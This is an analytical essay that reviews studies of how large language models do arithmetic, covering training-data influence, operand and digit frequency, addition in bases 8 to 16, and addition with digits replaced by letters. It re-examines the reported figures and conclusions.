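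In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. For the smaller model, 20 of the mathematical questions were two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7. The remaining mathematical questions asked for the slope of a line or, for the larger model, the solution of a linear equation. Both models wrote out their steps.

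For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included one with the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions this almost never happened. The researchers found answers to two of the smaller model's arithmetic problems, each pieced together from separate documents for the two steps, and none for the larger model. (The paper gives the smaller model's rate as 7.4%, although two out of 40 is 5%.)

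The answers might have been missing from the 5 million documents, which are only a sample of the training data. To check, Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample outside the top 500. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found a document with the answer to a step. For (5 + 4) × 2, for example, a long list of sums that included 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th. For one problem, they found the answers to both steps, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st.

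A highly ranked document that contained an answer may have ranked highly for another reason. For example, a page of exercises on the order of operations contains 5 − 3 = 2 and ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12. But it was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic problems, most of which cannot have needed 5 − 3.

Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models draw on procedural knowledge, meaning documents that show how to do a kind of calculation. One of their main reasons is that a document's influence on one problem often predicted its influence on others of the same type. This evidence is weaker for arithmetic than for slopes. Of the 190 pairs of arithmetic problems, 84 had a higher correlation than any pair matching an arithmetic problem with another kind of question, including control questions that looked similar but needed no calculation. For the smaller model's slope problems,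 the equivalent count was 120 of 190. The researchers also saw that similar wording and layout raised the correlations.

Ruis and colleagues computed influence on the whole written solution, so its wording affects the scores. Much of a solution to (7 − 4) × 7 consists of phrases like "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses", and a document can make these more likely without helping the model find that 3 × 7 is 21. They also noted that the specific numbers seemed to contribute little to the correlations. Their method treats the attention heads as fixed and leaves out the post-training data. The finding is therefore better evidence about how the models learned to lay out a calculation than about how they got the result of each step.

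Thousands of documents contain 7 − 4 = 3, so any single one might have little influence even if the model had memorized the answer. This repetition could explain a small influence, but it is a weaker explanation for a low ranking. The height of Mount Everest also appears in a great many documents, and ones that state it ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh for a question about the tallest mountain.

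Ruis and colleagues had another language model label the top 500 influential documents for each arithmetic problem. It labeled documents as containing similar operations on other kinds of numbers, such as much larger ones, 4,691 times, and as containing similar operations on similar numbers 2,246 times. If a model learns procedures for small numbers from calculations with quite different ones, the frequency of a particular operand should not matter much, and a gap between common and rare operands would be harder to explain. But the study did not test for such a gap, and its problems used only small numbers.

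Other researchers have changed the training data itself. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that pretraining on data generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, and that which skills improved depended on the type of data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that a short phase of such training helped when it came before training on the usual text. Both studies provide causal evidence that models can learn reusable procedures from examples, but neither varied how often particular operands appeared.

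### Counting numbers and changing their frequency

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about, say, a bag with 50 blue and 84 red marbles and checked whether the probabilities for "blue" and "red" as the next word matched the proportions. They counted the numbers in Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, as a stand-in for the models' training data. In all eight models without post-training, probabilities on the marble problems tended to be worse when the two numbers differed more in frequency (correlations from 0.55 to 0.71). After post-training, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to −0.61. The evidence is correlational, and numbers that differ in frequency often also differ in size, which changes the correct probabilities.

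Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, counted digits in the corpus for OLMo 2 and found a skew toward small ones. The skew was similar to Benford's law, which holds in many collections of numbers and gives the first digit *d* a probability of log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. They then tested six models on arithmetic and algebra problems whose answers contained all ten digits equally often. The models wrote too many small digits, especially 1. In Mistral-7B, the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer was even more likely to be small.

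Shao and colleagues traced the bias to neurons in the later layers that favor particular digits. In four models, they disabled the 0.01% of neurons that most favored 1 whenever the model was writing a digit. The models wrote fewer 1s, so these neurons cause part of the bias. But accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so the bias accounts for few of the errors. The link to the corpus is only a correlation between the neurons' preferences and digit frequencies (*r* = 0.949). Shao and colleagues say that showing a causal effect of the training data would require changing it.

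A bias toward common outputs, which is separate from the three routes, could also widen the accuracy gap between problems with common answers and problems with rare ones. A model that guesses common numbers when it is unsure will be right more often when the correct answer is common, even if it has stored no answers and handles all operands equally well.

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) changed the training data, though only for small models. They trained models of up to 124 million parameters on 10,000 short problems such as 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, with two to four single-digit operands. They left out every problem with 0 as an operand or as the whole answer, so 0 appeared only in answers such as 10. None of the models could then solve problems with 0. Two open models with a billion parameters, which had to learn new symbols for the digits, also failed.

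The researchers next added between 1 and 1,024 problems with 0 to the training set. A model that had first trained on English text without numerals reached more than 60% accuracy on new problems with 0 when given 64 of these examples, and more than 90% when given 1,024. A model without the language training needed about twice as many. Unlike the GPT-J experiment, this one kept the difficulty of the test problems constant, so the extra examples caused the improvement.

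Stored answers cannot explain most of this improvement. There are 27,512 possible four-operand problems with at least one 0 as an operand, so 1,024 examples cover only a small fraction of them. Four-operand problems made up more than a third of the test, so a model that failed on all the unseen ones could not have scored close to 90%. The remaining explanations are representation and procedure, which the experiment cannot separate because every added problem gave the model practice with both the symbol and the calculation.

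Another test gives some support to the representation explanation. Zeng and colleagues left out each of the other digits in turn and found that the models performed best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst when it was 0 or 9, or 0 or 7 in base 8. The embedding of a missing middle digit also resembled the embeddings of more of the other digits, so the model may have treated it as something between its neighbors. The researchers present this as initial evidence. A model that has never calculated with 0 is also very different from GPT-J, which was trained on even its rarest operands millions of times.

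In the other causal study, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and sentences that compare, for example, the areas of two countries. Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country they had seen more often. Later they favored the country in a certain position in the question, and finally, given enough comparison sentences, they mostly chose the correct country. When the researchers evened out how often countries appeared in the text, the early preference for common ones weakened and the models learned the task sooner.

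The same phases appeared in saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 models, where the evidence is observational. The preference for common countries peaked early and then faded, although some advantage for them remained. In the larger Pythia models, however, the multiplication gap between common and rare operands kept widening until the end of training, so a simple habit of guessing common numbers would explain that gap poorly.

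## Two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16

A test of operand frequency needs a public training corpus, and in 2023 the companies behind the most capable models did not publish theirs. Wu and colleagues used a test that doesn't need one, changing the number base in a very simple problem, the addition of two two-digit numbers. The models they tested are now far out of date, but people still cite the results as evidence that language models recite arithmetic from memory.

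### One task under different assumptions

Someone who asks for 27 + 62 rarely mentions base ten, because nearly everyone assumes it. Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function that depends on such assumptions:

*y* = *f*(*w*, *x*)

Here *f* is the task (addition), *x* is the input (27 and 62), *y* is the answer, and *w* is the set of background conditions, which includes the base. The conditions behind most examples in ordinary text are called the default world, and any other conditions are called counterfactual. A counterfactual base is therefore any base other than ten. A model may have seen such a base, but it is less common than base ten.

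The same input has different answers in base ten and base 9:

| Column | Base ten | Base 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 7 + 2 = nine; write 9 | 7 + 2 = nine; write 0 (nine minus nine), carry 1 |
| Left | 2 + 6 = eight; write 8 | 2 + 6 + 1 = nine; write 0, carry 1 |
| Answer | 89 | 100 |

Converting to base ten confirms the second answer. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7, or twenty-five, and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2, or fifty-six. Their sum is eighty-one, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9.

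Most tests vary only the input *x*, but this one varies *w*, here the number base. In slides on the paper, Wu and colleagues contrast one procedure that works in any base with a separate procedure for each base. A model that learned separate procedures would do well only in the bases it had practiced.

The paper applies the same idea to ten other tasks, such as running Python code in which list indexes start at 1 and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The models generally did worse under these unusual conditions too.

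### The sums and the comprehension check

For each of the five bases, the researchers drew 1,000 sums at random. In each prompt, they named the base, listed its digits and asked for the result. In a second run, they added "Let's think step by step" to elicit a chain of thought. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. They also tried open models, but these followed instructions so poorly that the researchers often could not extract an answer.

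A model might fail in base 9 because it overlooked the instruction and added in base ten. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked each model which number comes after a given one. The number after 78 is 79 in base ten but 80 in base 9, so a model that answers 80 has understood that it should use base 9. This comprehension check had 200 items per base, half with numbers ending in the base's highest digit, such as 78 in base 9, and half with numbers ending in 0, such as 70.

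The number after 70 is 71 in both base 9 and base 10, so a model that always counted in base 10 would still get half the items right. GPT-4 scored 90% in base 9, making 20 errors on 200 items. Even if all 20 errors were on the 100 numbers that end in 8, it got 80 of those right.

### GPT-4's accuracy by base

GPT-4's results were (in percent):

| Base | Sums, answer only | Sums, with chain of thought | Comprehension check |
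| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 |

Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 solved every base-ten sum but fewer than a quarter of the base-9 sums. Mistaking base 9 for base ten cannot account for most of this gap. If the check is reasonably reliable, GPT-4 made that mistake on at most about a fifth of the prompts, so it could still have scored about 80%.

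Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered it by 22 points in base 8. Wu and colleagues suggest that writing out steps sometimes hurts because the request to think step by step may lead a model to treat an easy problem as a hard one, or because the model may have memorized answers that it cannot derive. Memorization is conceivable in base 8, which has only 56 two-digit numbers and therefore 3,136 ordered pairs. But GPT-4 may also have used a less reliable method when it wrote out its steps, such as converting the numbers to base ten.

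The other three models did much worse outside base ten. Each cell below gives accuracy on the sums without a chain of thought, followed by the score on the comprehension check (in percent):

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base ten | Base 11 | Base 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.3 / 96.5 | 6.6 / 77.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 3.8 / 56.0 | 17.7 / 95.5 |
| Claude 1.3 | 22.3 / 64.5 | 0.2 / 47.5 | 99.8 / 100.0 | 6.6 / 41.0 | 32.4 / 77.5 |
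| PaLM-2 | 6.4 / 51.5 | 2.2 / 53.5 | 98.7 / 100.0 | 3.4 / 72.0 | 23.4 / 93.5 |

Some of these figures are stronger evidence than others. In base 8, GPT-3.5 almost always named the next number correctly but solved only one sum in twelve, so it understood the base but usually could not add in it. In base 9, Claude and PaLM-2 scored about 50% on this counting check, which is what a model would score if it always counted in base ten. Their low accuracy on base-9 sums may therefore mean only that they ignored the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues accept that a low check score confounds the result, but they also consider a low score a sign of overfitting to the default conditions, since every model passed the check in base ten.

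### Longer numbers

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 sums of three-digit and four-digit numbers, with a chain of thought. The last column of this table is not from their paper. It is the square of the two-digit accuracy (all figures in percent):

| Base | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits | Two-digit accuracy squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 24.0 | 36.2 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 32.2 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
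| 10 | 98.2 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 96.4 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 33.2 | 9.1 | 54.8 |

The researchers attributed the slower decline in base ten to memorization. They argued that longer sums should be harder for a model that has to work out the answers, but not for one that has memorized them.

I don't think the decline supports this.

If a procedure rarely makes errors, its accuracy falls slowly as the numbers get longer. Suppose that GPT-4 adds column by column, with the same independent chance of error in each column. A four-digit sum has twice as many columns as a two-digit sum, so its accuracy should be the square of the two-digit accuracy. This predicts a four-digit accuracy of 14.9% in base 9, where GPT-4 scored 14.6%, and 96.4% in base ten, where it scored only 83.4%. Base-ten accuracy therefore fell further than it would with independent column errors, which is the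 opposite of what memorized answers should produce. There are also 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so most of the test sums are unlikely to have appeared in GPT-4's training data.

The column-by-column account fits bases 11 and 16 worst. In base 16, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 9.1%, whereas the account predicts about 55%.

### Worked examples and better prompts

When Wu and colleagues put solved sums in the prompt, GPT-4 improved a great deal. Each example worked through the schoolbook method in the relevant base. For 25 + 68 in base 11, it first stated that 5 + 8 = 12, wrote down the 2 and carried the 1, and then added the left column. Accuracy on two-digit sums was (in percent):

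| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base ten | Base 11 | Base 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

"Collapse" fairly describes GPT-4's arithmetic outside base ten when it was given no examples, but the word is too strong for its results with 16 examples, when it solved 88.4% of the base-9 sums. The researchers emphasized the remaining gap of 11 to 13 points in bases 9, 11 and 16, and thought that more examples were unlikely to close it because the gains were leveling off. The gains did level off in base 9, where going from eight examples to 16 added 2.6 points, but the same increase added 7.3 points in base 11.

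The examples may have taught GPT-4 the method or given it single-digit sums to copy. Base 8 has 36 single-digit sums (counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one), and a worked example shows at most three of them, yet one example raised accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. GPT-4 must therefore have been able to produce nearly all the sums already, and the example prompted it to use them column by column. In base 9, which has 45 such sums, accuracy rose more gradually as the examples showed more of them. In bases 11 and 16, one example lowered accuracy. Wu and colleagues suspect that this has to do with the letters that only these two bases use as digits.

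They conceded that a better prompt might exist, but doubted that any prompt would close the gap completely. Other experiments suggest that prompts matter a good deal. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) had GPT-4 choose between two worked solutions to the same sum, one correct in base 9 and the other in base 10. When the task was to pick the base-9 solution and the prompt contained only general rules for judging, GPT-4 was right 20% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so it tended to choose the base-10 solution. With a prompt that added evaluation metrics and a reference answer, it was right more than 90% of the time.

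Something similar happens in small models from 2025 that write long chains of thought. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, asked such models questions like 6 + 3 in base 7. By default, the models mostly worked straight to an answer without checking it. Forcing the response to begin with a word such as "Okay", which tends to prompt a longer solution with more checking, raised accuracy by up to 60%. A low score in an unusual base can thus reflect how much work a model does by default. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) also compares base 7 with base ten in newer models.

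### Common bases beat nearby ones

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because bases 8 and 16 are more common in training text. Programmers use base 8 for Unix file permissions, for instance, and base 16 for memory addresses and web colors.

Four models were each tested with and without a chain of thought, and in seven of the eight cases accuracy was higher in both common bases than in either uncommon one. The exception was Claude with a chain of thought, which scored 1.4% in base 8 and 4.0% in base 11.

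The pattern resembles the operand-frequency effect in GPT-J, except that the frequency varies between kinds of problem instead of between numbers. A model with one reliable procedure for all bases should have no trouble in base 9 if it has none in base 8. Wu and colleagues call the pattern "a memorization-like effect", but memorized sums are only one possible cause. A model would also do best in the bases it had practiced most if it had learned a separate procedure for each base, or if it used the same column-by-column method everywhere but had to learn each base's single-digit sums separately.

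The evidence for a frequency effect is also weaker than it was for GPT-J. Nobody outside the companies could count how often each base appeared in the training text, so the researchers had to assume that bases 8 and 16 were common and bases 9 and 11 were not. They tested only these four, and both common bases are powers of two, which could affect the results for reasons other than frequency.

On four-digit sums, GPT-4 scored 14.6% in base 9 and 9.1% in base 16, so base 16 no longer had an advantage. If only the frequency of the base mattered, base 16 should have stayed ahead.

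Wu and colleagues concluded from these mixed results that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. GPT-4 solved far more sums in unfamiliar bases than a model could by guessing, and longer sums lowered its accuracy in every base, including ten. They took this as a sign that some of its ability carries over between bases, though its better results in common bases suggested to them that some does not. They also noted that, on most of their tasks, models that did better under default conditions did better under counterfactual ones. Two-digit addition is a poor example of that, because the base-ten scores are too close to 100%. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 and Claude in base ten (98.2%, against 99.0% and 98.7%), but much higher in base 9 (38.6%, against 9.8% and 0.9%).

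### Which sums were in the sample

For bases other than ten, Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-ten answer, so that a model could not get credit for ignoring the base. In bases 8 and 9, the two answers differ exactly when at least one column carries, so every sum in those samples had a carry. About 24% of the base-ten sums, which were not filtered this way, had no carry.

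Carrying makes addition harder, and this difference in selection could in principle have produced part of the gap. A short calculation shows how much. Out of all two-digit sums in base 9, about 24% have no carry. If the researchers had left these in and GPT-4 had solved all of them, its accuracy without a chain of thought would have been:

0.243 × 100% + 0.757 × 23.4% = 42.0%

In base 8, it would have been 86.6% instead of 82.3%. Because of this selection, GPT-4's headline figure of 23.4% is its accuracy on base-9 sums with a carry. Its accuracy on base-9 sums in general could be as high as 42%.

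The selection cannot explain why GPT-4 did so much better in base ten. GPT-4 solved all 1,000 base-ten sums, about 76% of which also had a carry, so the scores on sums with a carry are still 100% and 23.4%. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 18 base-ten sums wrong. Even if all 18 had a carry, its accuracy on such sums would still be about 97.6%.

Carrying can't explain the difference between bases 8 and 9 either, because every sum in both samples had a carry. In each sample, roughly 40% of the sums carried in both columns.

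Base 16 is less comparable because its answers can differ from base ten without a carry. A column that adds up to between ten and fifteen is written as a single letter, so 27 + 35 is 5C, where C stands for twelve. If the sample included numbers with letters, about 22% of the base-16 sums had no carry. Even if GPT-4 solved all of these, its overall accuracy of 63.0% would mean that it solved about 52% of the base-16 sums with a carry, still more than twice its accuracy in base 9.

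The rule for selecting sums matters most for scores near zero. Claude scored 0.2% in base 9, but a model that always added in base ten would score 0% on this sample and about 24% on a sample drawn without the rule, so Claude's score does not show a total inability to add.

### Unequal difficulty

Wu and colleagues chose bases close to ten partly to keep the difficulty similar, but acknowledged that they could not make it equal. They noted that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. Before selection, 61% of two-digit sums in base 9 have three-digit answers, compared with 60% in base ten. Among the base 9 sums they kept, 81% do.

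The order of GPT-4's scores does not match the number of single-digit sums to learn in each base, which is 36 in base 8, 45 in base 9, 55 in base ten, 66 in base 11 and 136 in base 16. By that measure, base 9 is easier than base ten and base 16 is by far the hardest. Yet without examples, GPT-4 did better on two-digit sums in base 16 than in base 9 or 11. Bases 8 and 9 are very similar in difficulty, but GPT-4's accuracy without a chain of thought differed by 59 points between them.

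The difficulty of a sum also depends on the method. For 27 + 62 in base 9, a model that can add only in base ten could convert the numbers to 25 and 56, add them, and convert the sum, 81, back to base 9. It could also add the original numbers as if they were in base ten, which gives 89, and then correct the answer. In a base *b* below ten, the correction adds 10 − *b* in the place of each column that carries. Both columns of 27 + 62 carry in base 9, so the correct answer is 89 + 1 + 10 = 100.

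Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, reused this set of sums and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to convert to base ten and back when asked to think step by step without examples. They blamed the low accuracy on the extra multiplications and divisions. This might also explain why GPT-4 found four-digit sums in base 16 so hard. Converting a two-digit number from base 16 only requires multiplying by 16, but converting a four-digit number also requires multiplying by 256 and 4,096, compared with 81 and 729 in base 9. This is only a conjecture, since longer numbers with letters may be difficult for other reasons.

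Conversion is a less convincing explanation for the two-digit results. Working out 2 × 9 + 7 should be easy for a model that scores 98% or more on two-digit addition. If converting, adding and converting back takes about seven steps, GPT-4 would have to get 13% of the steps wrong to get only 38.6% of base-9 sums right. That error rate is high for such small numbers, unless GPT-4 is much worse at dividing by nine than at the other steps.

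Wu and colleagues discuss the same problem for melodies. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key may recall it in the familiar key and then transpose it. They accept that low accuracy could come from this extra step, but reply that the models were free to use either method, and that relying on the familiar key may itself be a sign of overfitting to it. The same reply applies to arithmetic, but it supports a conclusion only about the model's method, not about whether it memorized the answers. A model that converts base-9 sums to base ten depends on base ten, but it may still calculate every sum. Later studies of model internals found models calculating base-8 sums through base ten.

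### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Adding column by column in base 9 requires knowing when to carry and knowing single-digit sums, such as 7 + 5 = 13. Zhu and colleagues examined GPT-4's base 16 errors by hand and attributed 81% of them to incorrect rules, a category that includes wrong single-digit sums. GPT-4 mostly followed the right procedure but used the wrong digits.

The researchers then tried to correct the digit errors. GPT-4 solved training problems, writing out the rules it used, and the researchers collected the rules that led to correct answers often enough. They put this list in the prompt for new problems. On two-digit sums with five worked examples, the list raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.0% to 86.1% in base 9, from 52.8% to 88.9% in base 11 and from 83.3% to 100% in base 16. These figures are rough because each base had only 100 test sums, divided among three lengths.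 But the content of the list clearly mattered. Averaged over all three bases and lengths, accuracy was 57.4% without the list, rose to 78.4% with it, and fell to 23.7% when the researchers replaced the list's answers with random ones.

In *Inductive or Deductive?*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) more completely separated finding the method from carrying it out. They showed GPT-4 eight solved sums without naming the base. GPT-4 had to work out the base and write a Python program to add in it. A computer then ran the program on new sums. The programs were correct in every base. When GPT-4 had to do the sums itself, with the base stated and no examples, it again did worse outside base ten. GPT-3.5 also struggled to work through a program itself that Python ran without error.

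GPT-4 could therefore describe a general method of addition while failing to carry it out. The program is easier to write than it may seem, because Python has a built-in function that reads numbers in any base up to 36. A correct program might just convert the numbers, add them and convert back. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that GPT-4 did poorly in base 9 because it didn't know what base 9 was.

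### People, time limits and missing skills

Most people cannot easily add in base 9 either. Wu and colleagues reply in their slides that this is probably true under a time limit, but that people might do much better with unlimited time. They draw on a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone can do in principle, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. They also ask why human performance should be the standard. They did not test people on the sums, so the claim about unlimited time is only a plausible hypothesis.

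A model that answers without a chain of thought must find the answer in a fixed amount of computation, much like a person with a strict time limit. A chain of thought relaxes that limit, but GPT-4 still solved only 38.6% of base-9 sums with one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even a chain of thought may not have given the models enough opportunity to show their ability. They suggest that worked examples provide more, and point out that a gap remained. But the rise from 38.6% to 88.4%, with no change to the weights, is also what one would expect if the model had more competence than its first attempt showed.

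Similar drops have led to a dispute over analogies between strings of letters. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to critics who showed that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on such analogies when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order. In one problem, the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t, and q a h v changes to q a h m. The last letter moves two places along the shuffled alphabet, so k w b f should change to k w b t.

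Webb and colleagues argued that this requires a skill other than analogy. A model has to find each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet by counting along a list, and language models were known to count badly. The researchers therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It usually used code to find the positions without being told to. It solved 40 of 60 problems in which letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 in which they moved by two, about as well as the human participants. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. The version with code did about equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it had probably not memorized the published problems.

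GPT-4 with code wrote long chains of thought, while the prompt for GPT-4 without code asked for only the answer, so some of the improvement may have come from writing out the reasoning. But one type of problem supports the explanation based on counting. When a sequence had to continue with a jump of two places, GPT-4 with code solved one problem out of ten, and that was the only one in which it used code to measure the jump.

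Webb and colleagues' argument about analogies applies only partly to addition. Counting along a shuffled alphabet is clearly separate from seeing an analogy, so a failure to count is weak evidence about analogical reasoning. But single-digit sums are part of addition. If GPT-4 does not know that 7 + 5 is 13 in base 9, and cannot work it out, then it really is worse at adding in base 9. The argument is stronger against the broader conclusion that a model which fails in base 9 has no general grasp of columns and carrying. GPT-4 could have that grasp without knowing the digit sums, and its improvement when Zhu and colleagues supplied the sums suggests that it did.

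## Addition with digits replaced by unfamiliar symbols

Moving from base 10 to base 9 changes both the number at which a column carries and many of the single-digit sums, so GPT-4's trouble with base 9 could come from either. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits 0 to 9 with ten unfamiliar symbols and kept every rule of base-10 addition. Columns still carry at ten, so a wrong answer cannot come from a different carry threshold.

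### A sum in letters

In the prompt that the researchers print, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9, in that order. The prompt doesn't say so. Instead it gives a table of all 55 single-letter sums, such as h + a = e and r + h = da, with instructions for the schoolbook method and two worked examples. A model can therefore find the answer without knowing which number each letter stands for. Here is 1364 + 2638 in both notations:

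| Column | Digits | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ones | 4 + 8 = 12; write 2, carry 1 | h + r = da; write a, carry d |
| Tens | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10; write 0, carry 1 | e + i + d = du; write u, carry d |
| Hundreds | 3 + 6 + 1 = 10; write 0, carry 1 | i + e + d = du; write u, carry d |
| Thousands | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4; write 4 | d + a + d = h; write h |
| Answer | 4002 | huua |

The prompt's table lists each pair in only one order, so for h + r a model has to look up r + h. A column with an incoming carry takes two lookups. In the tens column, e + i is c, and adding the carry, d, gives du.

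Yan and colleagues show one model's failed attempt at this sum. It got the ones column right but then wrote c + d = c, which is equivalent to 9 + 1 = 9. After more errors like this, it put the letters of its answer in the wrong order. The model was clearly attempting the method but made mistakes when applying the table.

### Accuracy with digits and with letters

The full test has 100,000 sums of numbers from 0 up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. It includes all pairs of numbers below 100, pairs of equal length from 3 to 20 digits, and extra pairs of very large numbers. Proprietary models and reasoning models, which are trained to write long solutions before answering, took only a tenth of the test. These are some of the results (in percent):

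| Model | Digits | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google) | 94.9 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 96.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 83.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model (Google) | 99.2 | 56.0 |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of at most 7.5% with symbols, but that is Claude's score. Four other models in this table scored higher, Gemini 2.5 Pro by a wide margin.

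Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns tied to the usual digits and have not learned the rules of addition. They define a rule as a procedure that works consistently on all valid inputs, and they expect a model that has learned one to do equally well in any notation. Even a pocket calculator would fail this standard, because it applies an exact procedure to any numbers that fit its display but has no keys for letters. Language models may have a similar limitation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that several models process ordinary sums digit by digit internally, and letters may not trigger the same processing.

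Any patterns Claude matches with ordinary digits cannot be stored answers, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ordered pairs of non-negative integers below 2⁶⁴.

The scores with letters are low partly because the numbers are long. Suppose a model is tested on equal numbers of sums of each length from 3 to 20 digits, and gets each column right 72% of the time, independently of the others. It would solve about 38% of the three-digit sums and 4% of the ten-digit sums, and score 7.5% overall, as Claude did. On the same assumptions, Claude's score with digits implies that it got 99.98% of columns right. Using letters therefore causes a large loss of accuracy even on a single column, but the overall score of 7.5% exaggerates that loss.

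Qwen2.5-7B did better on short sums, although Yan and colleagues give two breakdowns by length that disagree. On numbers of up to three digits, it solved 29% of the letter sums according to one and 55% according to the other. Both are far above its overall score of 0.6%.

### Swapping the operands

Addition is commutative, so *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. The schoolbook method produces the same carries in either order, so a model that applied it perfectly would get both orders right. Yan and colleagues tested 50,000 pairs of numbers in both orders, ten times each. They counted a violation if a model got one order right and the other wrong in at least five of the ten runs.

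The "up to 20%" in the paper's abstract refers to small models run at temperature 0, where a model always picks its highest-scoring token. The counts for the three models work out to between 15% and 27%.

Any model that makes mistakes will sometimes get only one order right. If its accuracy is *p* and its results on the two orders are independent, this happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The comparison with the observed rates is rough because of the five-run threshold (all figures in percent):

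| Model | Accuracy with digits | Observed violations | Violations expected from independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0 | 23.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 26.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 14.9 | 28.2 |

Violations were only about half as common as they would be if errors were independent. A model that solved a sum in one order was therefore more likely than usual to solve it in the other, which is expected if some sums are harder than others. An unreliable but fully general procedure would also produce violations, so a rate of 20% is weak evidence about whether a model uses rules.

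Pairs that a model solved ten times out of ten in one order and never in the other are better evidence. At temperature 0.7, which adds some randomness to the choice of tokens, the three small models had 1, 6 and 151 such pairs. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771, or 3.5% of the total. Random slips can hardly explain so many, so operand order does seem to affect how this model adds. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about Gemma 2 2B from its internals, which differed depending on which operand had more digits.

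Passing the test would not show that a model uses rules either. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained on equations whose symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next. In the transformer the paper examined, one attention head copied *c* as the answer to *ba* if the model had already seen *ab* = *c*, even when the order mattered and the copied answer was wrong. But the model was also nearly perfect on problems where it had nothing to copy, so transformers can learn to calculate with symbols that have no fixed meaning.

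### Longer numbers

Yan and colleagues also argue that if a model follows a rule, its accuracy should never rise as the numbers get longer. With ordinary digits, many models got worse at four to six digits, recovered at eight to ten and then declined again. They took this as a sign that the models use separate tricks for particular lengths. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that Gemma 2 2B had not learned one general algorithm for sums of up to nine digits.

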